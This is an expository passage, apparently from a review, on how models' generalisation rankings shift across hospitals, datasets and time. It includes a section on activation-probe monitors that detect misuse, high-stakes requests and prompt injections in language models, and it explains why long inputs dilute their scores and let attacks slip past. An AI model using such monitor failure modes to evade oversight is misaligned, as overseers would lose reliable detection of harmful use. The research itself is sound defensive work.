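In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained the same CNN on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They also tested it on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

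They measured each model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
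| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within either hospital, the model trained on both was about as good as the one trained on that hospital alone, so the 0.931 in the last row doesn't show a large gain from more data. The model trained on both gained mainly on comparisons between patients from different hospitals, where knowing the hospital helps a great deal.

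A rule that ignores the X-ray and simply ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient already does well on the mixed test. If a is the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, b is the share of the other images that come from NIH, and ties count as half, then

AUC = (a + b) / 2

Here a is about 0.92 and b about 0.80, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

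To test whether the network used this difference, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but they varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, mixed test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
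| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The five models rank in exactly the opposite order in Indiana and on the mixed test (Kendall's tau = −1). They all have the same architecture, so the training data alone produced the reversal. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and each AUC there is uncertain by about ±0.09, so models next to each other in the ranking could easily swap ranks. The drop in AUC from the mixed test to Indiana is better established, since it was statistically significant for all four models trained on unbalanced sets and absent for the one trained on the balanced set.

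The network could identify the hospital in many ways. A CNN trained for that purpose recognised more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right differed in style between hospitals, but most regions of an NIH image were enough by themselves to identify its source. Another CNN separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays with no errors. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and their patients had different rates of pneumonia, so a model trained and used in a single hospital can still learn this kind of shortcut.

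A model's alarms can also be much less reliable in one place than in another, even when its AUC is similar. The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.815 in Indiana. When the alarm threshold was set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases in each place, 49% of flagged patients at Mount Sinai had pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in Indiana, mostly because the disease was much rarer there.

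### Tumour detection at an unseen hospital

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for real-world shifts, turned this problem into a standard test called Camelyon17. A model must predict whether the centre of a 96-by-96-pixel image of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer. The data come from five hospitals. Miller and colleagues describe 302,436 training images from three of them and 85,054 test images from another. Those test images come from ten slides, and images from the same slide share a stain and a patient, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

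Retraining the same architecture with a new random seed can change its accuracy at the test hospital by more than the gap between competing training methods, so a ranking based on one run per method is weak evidence on this task. For many photograph datasets, models fell along a single line when their accuracy on new data was plotted against their accuracy on familiar data. The variation between seeds may partly explain why this pattern failed for tissue images.

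*Inside-Out*, a study of how vision transformers generalise, shows how much the starting weights matter. It trained one transformer design on Camelyon17 from six sets of starting weights, one random and five from different kinds of pretraining. The table gives average accuracy at the three training hospitals and at the two others.

| Starting weights | Training hospitals | New hospitals |
|---|---|---|
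| ImageNet-21K | 97.9% | 91.7% |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 96.4% | 90.8% |
| CLIP, LAION data | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| CLIP, OpenAI's version | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Random | 93.4% | 68.6% |
| MAE (filling in hidden parts of images) | 91.2% | 83.6% |

Only the last two rows change order, so tau is 0.87. Of those two models, the randomly initialized transformer leads by 2.2 points at the training hospitals but trails by 15 at the new ones. Each figure averages results from several training settings, some of which adjusted only the final layer. A different choice of settings might remove the small lead but would be less likely to remove the 15-point deficit.

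The architecture was the same throughout, but pretraining changed its accuracy at new hospitals by up to 23 points. Unequal pretraining could therefore distort a comparison of architectures here, as it could on ImageNet.

### Pathology models that encode the medical centre

Pathologists increasingly use foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tissue images. These models convert an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a smaller model uses these features to predict a diagnosis. Even after the extra pretraining, the features still contain information about which hospital the image came from.

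*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) tested ten pathology foundation models and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. When a classifier built on these features mistook one cancer type for another, the cause was often nearby images in the feature space that came from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, found that the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from the features of all but one of the models it tested.

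PathoROB extends this test to 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its robustness index measures whether images with similar features tend to share their biology or their medical centre, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). The index is high if a breast tumour's nearest neighbours are breast tumours from other hospitals, and low if they are healthy tissue from the same hospital.

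*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* summarises an analysis by Kömen and colleagues in which 20 models had robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for differences between medical centres did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

The ranking of these models seems fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored 20 of them with a different measure on three benchmarks, and the rankings correlated at about 0.90. This helps someone choose a finished model, but it doesn't show that architecture explains the ranking, because the models also differ in size and pretraining.

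Further training can change a model's robustness without changing its architecture. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB index of every model it tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. The scores tended to converge at about 0.9, so much of the original difference between models disappeared. The fine-tuned models' features separated biological classes slightly less well on some data.

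The index describes a model's features, but a diagnosis classifier built on them may not use all the information they contain. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee accurate diagnosis at a new hospital, and a model with a low score could still work well if its classifier doesn't use the traces of the hospital in the features.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The bracket experiment showed this with toy networks, and their paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* showed it with medical networks.

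In one case, the researchers trained CNNs to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The models had similar scores on the ordinary test but differed more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The researchers could not tell from the ordinary test which model would perform best with the new camera.

The other case used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The researchers trained recurrent networks with different cell types, including the LSTM, and used several random seeds for each type. They then shifted the records in time, which left patients' blood values unchanged but altered cues from hospital routine, such as the hour at which staff take samples. The shift affected networks differently even when they had similar scores on the unshifted records. These differences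 appeared between seeds of the same cell type as well as between cell types.

Averaging over seeds would give a fairer comparison of the cell types than one run of each, but it would not show how the single copy the hospital installs will behave.

### Recurrent networks, temporal CNNs and transformers in intensive care

Intensive-care units record vital signs and laboratory results over time, so their data are well suited to comparing sequence models. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks (GRUs), temporal CNNs and transformers to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

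The researchers used four databases with 334,812 stays. AUMCdb comes from one Dutch hospital, HiRID from one Swiss hospital and MIMIC from one American hospital, while eICU combines data from 208 American hospitals. They trained models on each database separately and on every combination of three, then tested them on all four. The table shows the GRU's AUC on each database when trained on that database and when trained on the other three.

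| Test database | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | 0.839 → 0.827 | 0.885 → 0.856 | 0.753 → 0.742 |
| HiRID | 0.859 → 0.785 | 0.826 → 0.683 | 0.785 → 0.746 |
| eICU | 0.856 → 0.828 | 0.875 → 0.804 | 0.741 → 0.711 |
| MIMIC | 0.869 → 0.839 | 0.876 → 0.835 | 0.816 → 0.787 |

The loss depends heavily on the hospital and the task. It is largest for kidney injury at the Swiss hospital, perhaps partly because the hospitals record urine output differently. The definition of kidney injury uses urine output. HiRID, the Swiss database, stores it as a rate, but the researchers had to calculate the rate from volumes in the other databases.

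The three architectures only partly kept their order on the new databases. Each of the 12 combinations of task and database gives three pairs of architectures, or 36 in total. Between the familiar test and the new one, 23 pairs kept their order, 11 reversed and 2 were tied on the familiar test, which gives a tau of 0.33. The best architecture on the familiar test was also the best on the new database in only 6 of the 12 combinations, counting one in which two architectures tied for first on the familiar test.

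Most of this disorder is probably not worth acting on. In none of the 11 reversed pairs was the gap larger than 0.025 on either test, and the standard errors were often between 0.003 and 0.01. The likeliest exception is kidney injury at the Swiss hospital. The transformer came last on this task in all four databases when it had trained on the same database. These are the results on HiRID:

| Training data | GRU | Temporal CNN | Transformer |
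|---|---|---|---|
| HiRID | 0.826 | 0.824 | 0.803 |
| AUMCdb | 0.645 | 0.640 | 0.693 |
| eICU | 0.707 | 0.715 | 0.732 |
| MIMIC | 0.709 | 0.689 | 0.735 |
| The other three together | 0.683 | 0.679 | 0.702 |

When models were tested on HiRID without having trained on it, the transformer ranked first with every training set. Its lead in the last row is small compared with the error, but chance is a less convincing explanation for its leads after training on AUMCdb and MIMIC. It's still hard to credit attention for this result, because the transformer was unusually poor at predicting kidney injury elsewhere. When trained and tested on MIMIC, it had an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.876 for the GRU. A network that fitted its training data less closely may also have relied less on local recording habits that didn't carry over to the Swiss data. The researchers tried only ten random combinations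 of settings per model type and training set, so a better-tuned transformer might lose this advantage.

### What training on several hospitals changed

The GRU predicted sepsis better at every new database when trained on three databases together than when trained on the best single one. For kidney injury, the combined training gave worse predictions than the best single database in all four cases. But nobody knows in advance which single database will be best, and a poor choice can make predictions much worse. Combining databases mainly protects against that. On MIMIC, the GRU's AUC for kidney injury was 0.848 with training data from eICU, 0.641 with data from HiRID and 0.835 with the three databases combined.

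Rockenschaub and colleagues tested five training methods designed to help models generalise, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. One of them, VREx, penalises a model for having unequal errors across the training databases. It raised the AUC for kidney injury on HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it on eICU from 0.804 to 0.656.

The pooled models also often overestimated risk at the new hospital. A model can predict a 20% risk for a group in which 10% fall ill and still have a high AUC, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients.

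A stable AUC can also be misleading. The temporal CNN trained to predict sepsis on eICU scored 0.753 there and 0.771 on MIMIC, but the same design trained on MIMIC scored 0.824. MIMIC's patients were easier to rank, and the imported model ranked them less accurately than the local one did. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a comparison model on the new hospital's own data where there is enough of it.

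Other studies disagree about how far pooled data from several hospitals can replace local data. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, found that one model trained across the hospitals in eICU transferred well to other hospitals in the same database, even compared with models retrained on local data. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* reports the opposite for a model that predicts whether a hospitalized child will need intensive care. The model had worked well on data from many hospitals but did much worse at one new site, where models trained locally with the same method did very well.

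The outcome may explain the difference, because whether a child moves to intensive care depends on free beds, staffing and local rules as well as on the illness. Two hospitals can treat identical children differently, which is concept shift.

### Simpler models on the same records

Rockenschaub and colleagues compared only neural networks. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Burger, Sergeev and colleagues, 2024) compared neural networks with linear regression and LightGBM, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees. One version of LightGBM used only the latest value of each measurement, and the other used hand-designed summaries of the patient's history. The neural networks were a GRU, a transformer, xLSTM (an extended LSTM) and Mamba, a newer recurrent design.

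They predicted four kinds of deterioration. The table averages their published AUCs, multiplied by 100, over the four tasks and five American and European databases. In the first column, each model trained on the database it was tested on. In the second, it trained on the other four.

| Model | Same database | New database |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, history | 90.4 | 88.2 |
| GRU | 89.3 | 86.9 |
| xLSTM | 89.0 | 86.3 |
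| LightGBM, latest values | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Mamba | 88.9 | 86.4 |
| Transformer | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| Linear regression | 86.6 | 84.3 |

On average, the same models rank best and worst on familiar and new databases, and the five in between are within 0.7 points of each other in each case. LightGBM with the patient's history also came first in 18 of the 20 individual comparisons on familiar databases and 16 of the 20 on new ones. Choosing it for its score on familiar databases would therefore usually have been a good choice for new ones.

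The hand-designed summaries seem to matter more than the trees. Without them, LightGBM did no better than the GRU on familiar databases. On new ones it matched the GRU, although the GRU could use the patient's whole history and LightGBM had only the latest values. The networks apparently learned little from the history that improved predictions on these new databases beyond what the latest values allowed.

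The transformer's poor result on kidney injury in the earlier study is more likely to come from a difference in tuning or implementation than from anything inherent in attention. Burger and colleagues' transformer was only 0.6 points behind the GRU when predicting kidney problems on MIMIC, compared with almost 10 points in Rockenschaub and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the two tasks involve predicting different distances ahead.

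A larger change in patients did reverse the ranking. PICdb is a Chinese database of children whose average age is under one year, while the average in the other databases is over 60. These are the AUCs, again multiplied by 100, for two of the four tasks:

| Model | General decline, same | General decline, new | Circulatory failure, same | Circulatory failure, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, history | 90.3 | 79.6 | 96.8 | 87.5 |
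| Transformer | 88.0 | 66.0 | 96.0 | 87.1 |
| GRU | 87.8 | 66.1 | 96.0 | 87.6 |
| LightGBM, latest values | 85.6 | 74.3 | 94.7 | 89.3 |
| Linear regression | 85.3 | 67.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 |

With training data from PICdb, both networks beat the two models that use only the latest values, but without it they lose to both. Mamba and xLSTM show the same pattern on these two tasks. The other two tasks don't show it, and PICdb is small, so the evidence is only suggestive. One possible explanation is that patterns over time that the networks learned from adults don't hold in infants, whose normal heart rate and blood pressure are very different.

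In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) moved models that predict death, length of stay and readmission between MIMIC and a university hospital in Dresden. Models of low and medium complexity, such as generalised additive models (which add up a separate curve for each measurement), transferred significantly better than highly complex ones and needed less local data. Complex models performed better only when a hospital had a large dataset of its own.

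Burger and colleagues' results only partly fit this. LightGBM with the patient's history beat linear regression by almost 4 points on new databases, even though it is far more complex. One possible reason is the training data. A model trained on a single hospital, as in Bohlen and colleagues' transfer test, can learn any of that hospital's habits as if they were facts about patients, and a more flexible model can learn more of them. When the training data include several hospitals, habits that differ between them become less useful for prediction.

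The best model may also depend on whether a hospital can train it further on its own patients or has to use an imported model unchanged. Burger and colleagues pretrained a GRU on every database except HiRID, then trained it further on HiRID patients. It matched or outperformed LightGBM trained only on HiRID, although LightGBM had usually led when both were trained from scratch.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

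The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely adopted system that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Its evaluations show that a model already in use can perform differently from what its reported results suggest. They don't compare architectures, so they can't show whether another kind of model would have performed better at new hospitals.

Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model at a hospital in Michigan and found that it performed considerably worse than its developer had reported. Cull and colleagues later found it effective using data from Greenville, in the United States. Bohlen and colleagues cite the two studies as an example of how mixed the results of external tests can be. Both findings can be correct, since a model can work at one hospital and fail at another, so a third hospital could not safely assume either outcome.

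Part of any such disagreement may come from how researchers define sepsis. No single test establishes it, so they infer it from signs of organ failure and from treatment for infection. In Rockenschaub and colleagues' data, 6.6% of the Swiss stays had sepsis, while an earlier study of the same database reported a rate as high as 37%. They required at least three days of antibiotics and suspect that the earlier study counted shorter courses. The same predictions could therefore look accurate under one definition and poor under the other.

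## Misuse and risk detectors for language models

Companies that run language models need to detect when someone asks for help with a cyberattack, or when a user relies on the model for a decision that could do serious harm. They can have a second language model check every conversation, but this can double the running cost. A cheaper option is a probe, a small classifier that works on numbers the first model has already computed.

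A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token by a long list of numbers, the token's activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the list has 8,192 numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zⱼ = θ·aⱼ

Here aⱼ denotes the activations of token j, θ the weights, and zⱼ the token's score. A monitor must produce one score for the whole conversation, so the main architectural choice is how to combine the token scores.

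### Six ways to combine token scores

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six designs. For a text of n tokens, they calculate:

| Probe | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n |
| Maximum | max(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) |
| Last token | zₙ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest mean of z over any T tokens in a row |
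| Softmax | Σ wⱼzⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(zⱼ/φ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/φ) |
| Attention | Σ wⱼ(v·aⱼ), with wⱼ = exp(q·aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·aₖ) |

The softmax probe is close to the mean when φ is large and close to the maximum when φ is small. The attention probe learns one list of weights, q, to determine how much each token counts and another, v, to determine how dangerous it looks.

Suppose ordinary tokens score −1, the 20 tokens of a harmful passage score 4 each, and the probe flags a text when its mean token score is above 0. In a text of 40 tokens, the mean is (20 × 4 − 20)/40 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the mean is (80 − 980)/1,000 = −0.9, so the probe misses the same passage. A probe that used the maximum token score instead would flag both texts, because the maximum is 4 in each.

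But a maximum is more likely to cause a false alarm as a text gets longer. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above 0, a harmless text of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance. A rolling mean over ten tokens is a compromise that still gives the harmful passage a score of 4, but gives only −0.4 when a single harmless token scores 5 among neighbours at −1.

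Attention can also dilute a harmful passage when the surrounding text is long. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 1,000-token text scores about 2.8. With 900,000 ordinary tokens around the same passage, the score drops to −0.98, because the ordinary tokens together outweigh the harmful ones.

### From synthetic conversations to real ones

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes interactions, such as medical or investment advice, in which a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training messages. It first generated pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote a message for each situation. In one pair, the high-stakes situation is a class discovering that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and the low-stakes one is another class losing interest in composting.

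The probes were tested on six other datasets. Five contain text written by people, including medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, and social media posts about mental health. The sixth contains artificial dialogues in which a language model uses software tools. The average text length in these datasets ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 in the synthetic data.

The probes' AUC, the measure used for the hospital models, was above 0.99 on synthetic test messages and averaged about 0.916 on the six datasets. On those datasets, the attention, softmax and mean probes did best, and the last-token probe did consistently badly. The two designs based on a maximum came close to the best probes only on the doctor–patient conversations, where a few specific words may determine the stakes. In the other datasets, the stakes often depended on the whole conversation.

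The order among the top three is uncertain. Attention had the highest average on the development data, but softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. With little training data, the mean probe was strongest. McKenzie and colleagues don't rank the six designs on the synthetic messages, so their results can't show whether the order changed on new data.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for attention. On two datasets of harmful and harmless answers, a probe with learned attention did worse than a matched mean probe, both on the language model it was trained for and on others. The paper suggests that when harmful examples are rare, training gives the probe little guidance on which tokens to weight. Balancing the two classes helped a lot, but the attention probe still did worse on long answers.

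The main advantage of probes over language models as monitors is that they need much less computation. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for a language model with 8 billion parameters. It was about as accurate as medium-sized language models. The best monitor was Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to judge the stakes, although its average AUC is listed as 0.929 in one place in the article and 0.970 in another. With a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

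### From short prompts to very long ones

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes on a larger change in prompt length. They trained the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on prompts filled with program code. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

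They expected averaging to fail on such inputs and designed alternatives. All but the linear probes first pass each token's activations through a small network, giving yⱼ. MultiMax then uses several learned scorers, called heads, and adds up the highest score that each one gives to any token:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

The rolling attention probe applies the attention formula within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. The researchers also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions.

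The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each detector flagged and the percentage of attacks it missed. The probes were trained only on short prompts, except the one marked otherwise.

| Detector | Short, harmless flagged | Short, attacks missed | Long, harmless flagged | Long, attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05 | 13.69 | 0.5 | 99.13 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 9.98 | 0.0 | 87.88 |
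| MultiMax | 0.3 | 15.31 | 7.76 | 0.4 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12 | 9.51 | 82.14 | 0.0 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 8.58 | 1.23 | 3.03 |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1 | 9.74 | 1.72 | 4.76 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 9.40 | 1.17 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 8.58 | 0.7 | 6.06 |

On short prompts, the attention probe missed fewer attacks than MultiMax and had the same rate of false alarms. On long prompts, it missed almost nine attacks in ten, while MultiMax missed almost none but flagged about one harmless prompt in 13. The 20-head version flagged most harmless prompts. Rolling attention and AlphaEvolve's design missed few attacks and raised few false alarms.

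The article's error rates show that attention probes raise too few alarms on long inputs, although one passage says they raise too many. The attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so its scores on long inputs were probably too low for a threshold chosen on short ones. A separate threshold for long inputs might catch some of the attacks it missed.

The overall ranking also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues combine all the error rates, including those on other kinds of prompts, into one weighted average. They state that a missed attack has a weight of 5 and a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, but their published averages, 3.53% for attention and 5.35% for MultiMax, match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the stated weight, the averages would be about 7.3% and 7.0%, and MultiMax would rank above attention. Rolling attention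 ranks well ahead of both with either weight.

These trials give unusually good evidence about architecture because the probes used the same activations and, with the one exception, the same training data. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the copy that did best on validation data. When they resampled those runs, the rolling attention probe beat plain attention more than 99% of the time but was level with AlphaEvolve's design, so there is no clear winner among the best probes. The typical copy of the best design had an average error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean probe. Choosing the best seed lowered the error by 0.8 points on average.

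More suitable training data can make up for a weaker architecture, as the second-to-last row shows. But training on long prompts cost 22 times as much because their activations don't fit in the processors' memory. A better way of combining tokens gave similar accuracy without that expense.

Plain attention may still be a good choice when inputs resemble the training data. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets, such as questions about ethics and news topics, with training and test data from the same source. Attention and AlphaEvolve's design tied for the highest median AUC at 0.983, and rolling attention scored 0.979. Those scores alone would give an engineer a slight reason to choose attention over rolling attention, even though attention failed on long prompts.

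### Holding out whole datasets

Many detectors look for malicious prompts, including prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as an email that a language model processes for its user. Researchers often pool several public datasets and split the pool at random into training and test sets. A classifier can then do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, as with the X-rays pooled from two hospitals. This can happen when one dataset contains only attacks and another only ordinary office emails.

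*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. Merging two similar datasets left 17 for testing. Fomin trained a linear probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The table compares the AUC on random splits with the AUC on unseen datasets, for probes on four language models.

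| Language model | Random split | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

The probe on Llama ranks last on the random split but second on unseen datasets, where it scores well ahead of both probes on Qwen models. The random-split scores are too close to justify choosing any one of the four over the others.

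A classifier using Llama's activations could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy. But Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the whole drop. When he removed 14 features he had identified as shortcuts, the AUC hardly changed, perhaps because other features carried the same information.

He also compared three classifiers on Llama's activations, using only unseen datasets. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.912, a small neural network had 0.841, and a linear probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder had 0.838. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. The plain linear probe was the sole most accurate classifier on only 3 of the 17 datasets, but two of those were large, which helped its overall result. On Gemma, the sparse version did better, with 76.2% accuracy to the plain probe's 68.3%.

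Some tests use new types of attack but familiar types of harmless prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that its detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training data, with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, so the result is little evidence of how often the detector would wrongly flag a new kind of ordinary traffic. False alarm rates can vary widely. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), the same baseline classifier wrongly flagged between 6.4% and 33.6% of harmless prompts in one test set, depending on which dataset it was trained on.

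A detector can also score slightly below a rival on familiar data but outperform its rivals on other datasets. According to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), the detector ARBITER came second on one of its training datasets, 0.31 points behind the leader. Among detectors trained on the same data, it came first in five of six tests on other datasets. ARBITER is a language model trained to weigh the arguments that a prompt is safe against the arguments that it is harmful, so it differs from its rivals in training as well as design.

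### Whether the test sets resemble real use

McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations from their test sets and balanced the rest so that half were high-stakes. Real traffic contains many ambiguous conversations, and high-stakes ones are probably rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, and a probe flags 43% of high-stakes conversations and 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 430 high-stakes ones and 9,990 others, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. On a balanced test set, about 98% would be correct.

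The labels are another weak point, because GPT-4o wrote the training messages and labelled all the test data. The researchers checked a sample by hand, and their labels matched GPT-4o's 87% of the time and one another's 78% of the time. The probes may therefore have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although people don't fully agree on what counts as high stakes.

Kramár and colleagues used real user traffic for their short harmless prompts, but assembled the long ones artificially from code. It is also important to test harmless requests that closely resemble attacks, since a security engineer may ask about the same weaknesses as an attacker. The rolling attention probe flagged 6.7% of short requests of this kind, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore tests harmless lookalikes separately from ordinary prompts.

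A threshold that works on one source of prompts may not work on another. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across unseen datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of detectors can also change with the permitted rate of false alarms. At 3.0% false alarms, Fomin's probe caught 60.4% of injections planted in outside material, compared with 27.4% for Llama Guard, a language model from Meta trained to moderate conversations. At 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5%, compared with 37.3% for Meta's much smaller Prompt Guard 2.

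Labelled examples from the setting where a probe will be used can improve it. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the new datasets improved McKenzie and colleagues' probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Another approach is a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues' cascade had a lower average error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges of most of the options they compared overlap.

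## How to test generalisation before deployment

Some prompt detectors fail badly on long prompts, which a developer who tested them only on short ones would have missed. Existing methods revealed this once they were applied to a test set of long prompts. Most of the work in testing generalisation is deciding what to test on. Engineers should decide this before they see any scores, because afterwards it is tempting to keep the tests that favour a preferred model.

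### Stating the conditions of use

Engineers in driving and aviation use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system is meant to handle. A useful description of this domain lists the places, seasons, users and equipment, the range of each important input, and what the system should do outside that range. For a flood model, it would include the largest flood the system has to handle, and for a prompt detector, the longest prompt. It should also include the time and energy available for each decision and how serious each kind of error is, since the ranking of forecasts for record heat depended on how heavily false alarms counted in the score.

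No list of the conditions a network could meet in deployment is complete, but comparing one with the training data shows which conditions are missing from the data and should be tested.

### Holding out places, periods and extremes

Engineers should divide whole environments into three groups before training any model. With twelve hospitals, for example, they could use eight for training, two for choosing settings, and two only for the final comparison. All records from one patient, river or flight belong in the same group. Any step fitted to data, such as scaling the inputs or choosing variables, should use only the training group.

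Splitting the data by place and time gives three useful tests: a known place in a later period, a new place in the same period, and a new place in a later period. Separate scores are useful because a model that performs well in new places may still perform badly when conditions change over time. If the conditions of use include extremes, engineers can also withhold the extremes from training, compare the candidates on them, and then train the final model on all the data.

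Synthetic extremes can exceed any on record, as the design storms did for Swiss rivers, but without measured outcomes testers can't confirm that a model's response is accurate. Changing one factor at a time, as in the driving simulator, helps find the cause of a failure. If a model's outputs affect its next inputs, the candidates need a closed-loop test, ideally in simulation first and then in fewer real trials.

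### Training period against test period

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) arrange the results of a test over time in a table with one row for each training cutoff and one column for each test period. Each cell holds the score of a model trained on all data up to the row's cutoff and tested on data from the column's period. The diagonal gives the usual result, which is the score on held-out data from the last training period. Cells for later periods show how the model would have done if its owner had kept using it without retraining.

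They filled in such tables for 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks (1905–2013), 300,000 Amazon reviews (2014–2023), and the titles and abstracts of scientific papers (2000–2025). The models had to predict the student's sex, the reviewer's star rating and the paper's subject. Each result is an average over five seeds for the portraits and three for the text.

The table below summarises the results for the reviews. The first number in each cell is the error on the last training period, and the second is the average error on all later periods. Error is measured as mean squared error, with each star rating weighted equally, and lower is better. Each figure averages three models of different sizes. The feed-forward models ignore word order.

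| Trained up to | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | 0.86 → 1.10 | 0.78 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| Early 2017 | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.86 | 0.68 → 0.78 | 0.73 → 0.82 |
| Early 2020 | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.72 → 0.81 | 0.67 → 0.75 | 0.73 → 0.80 |
| Early 2023 | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.74 → 0.82 | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.73 → 0.79 |

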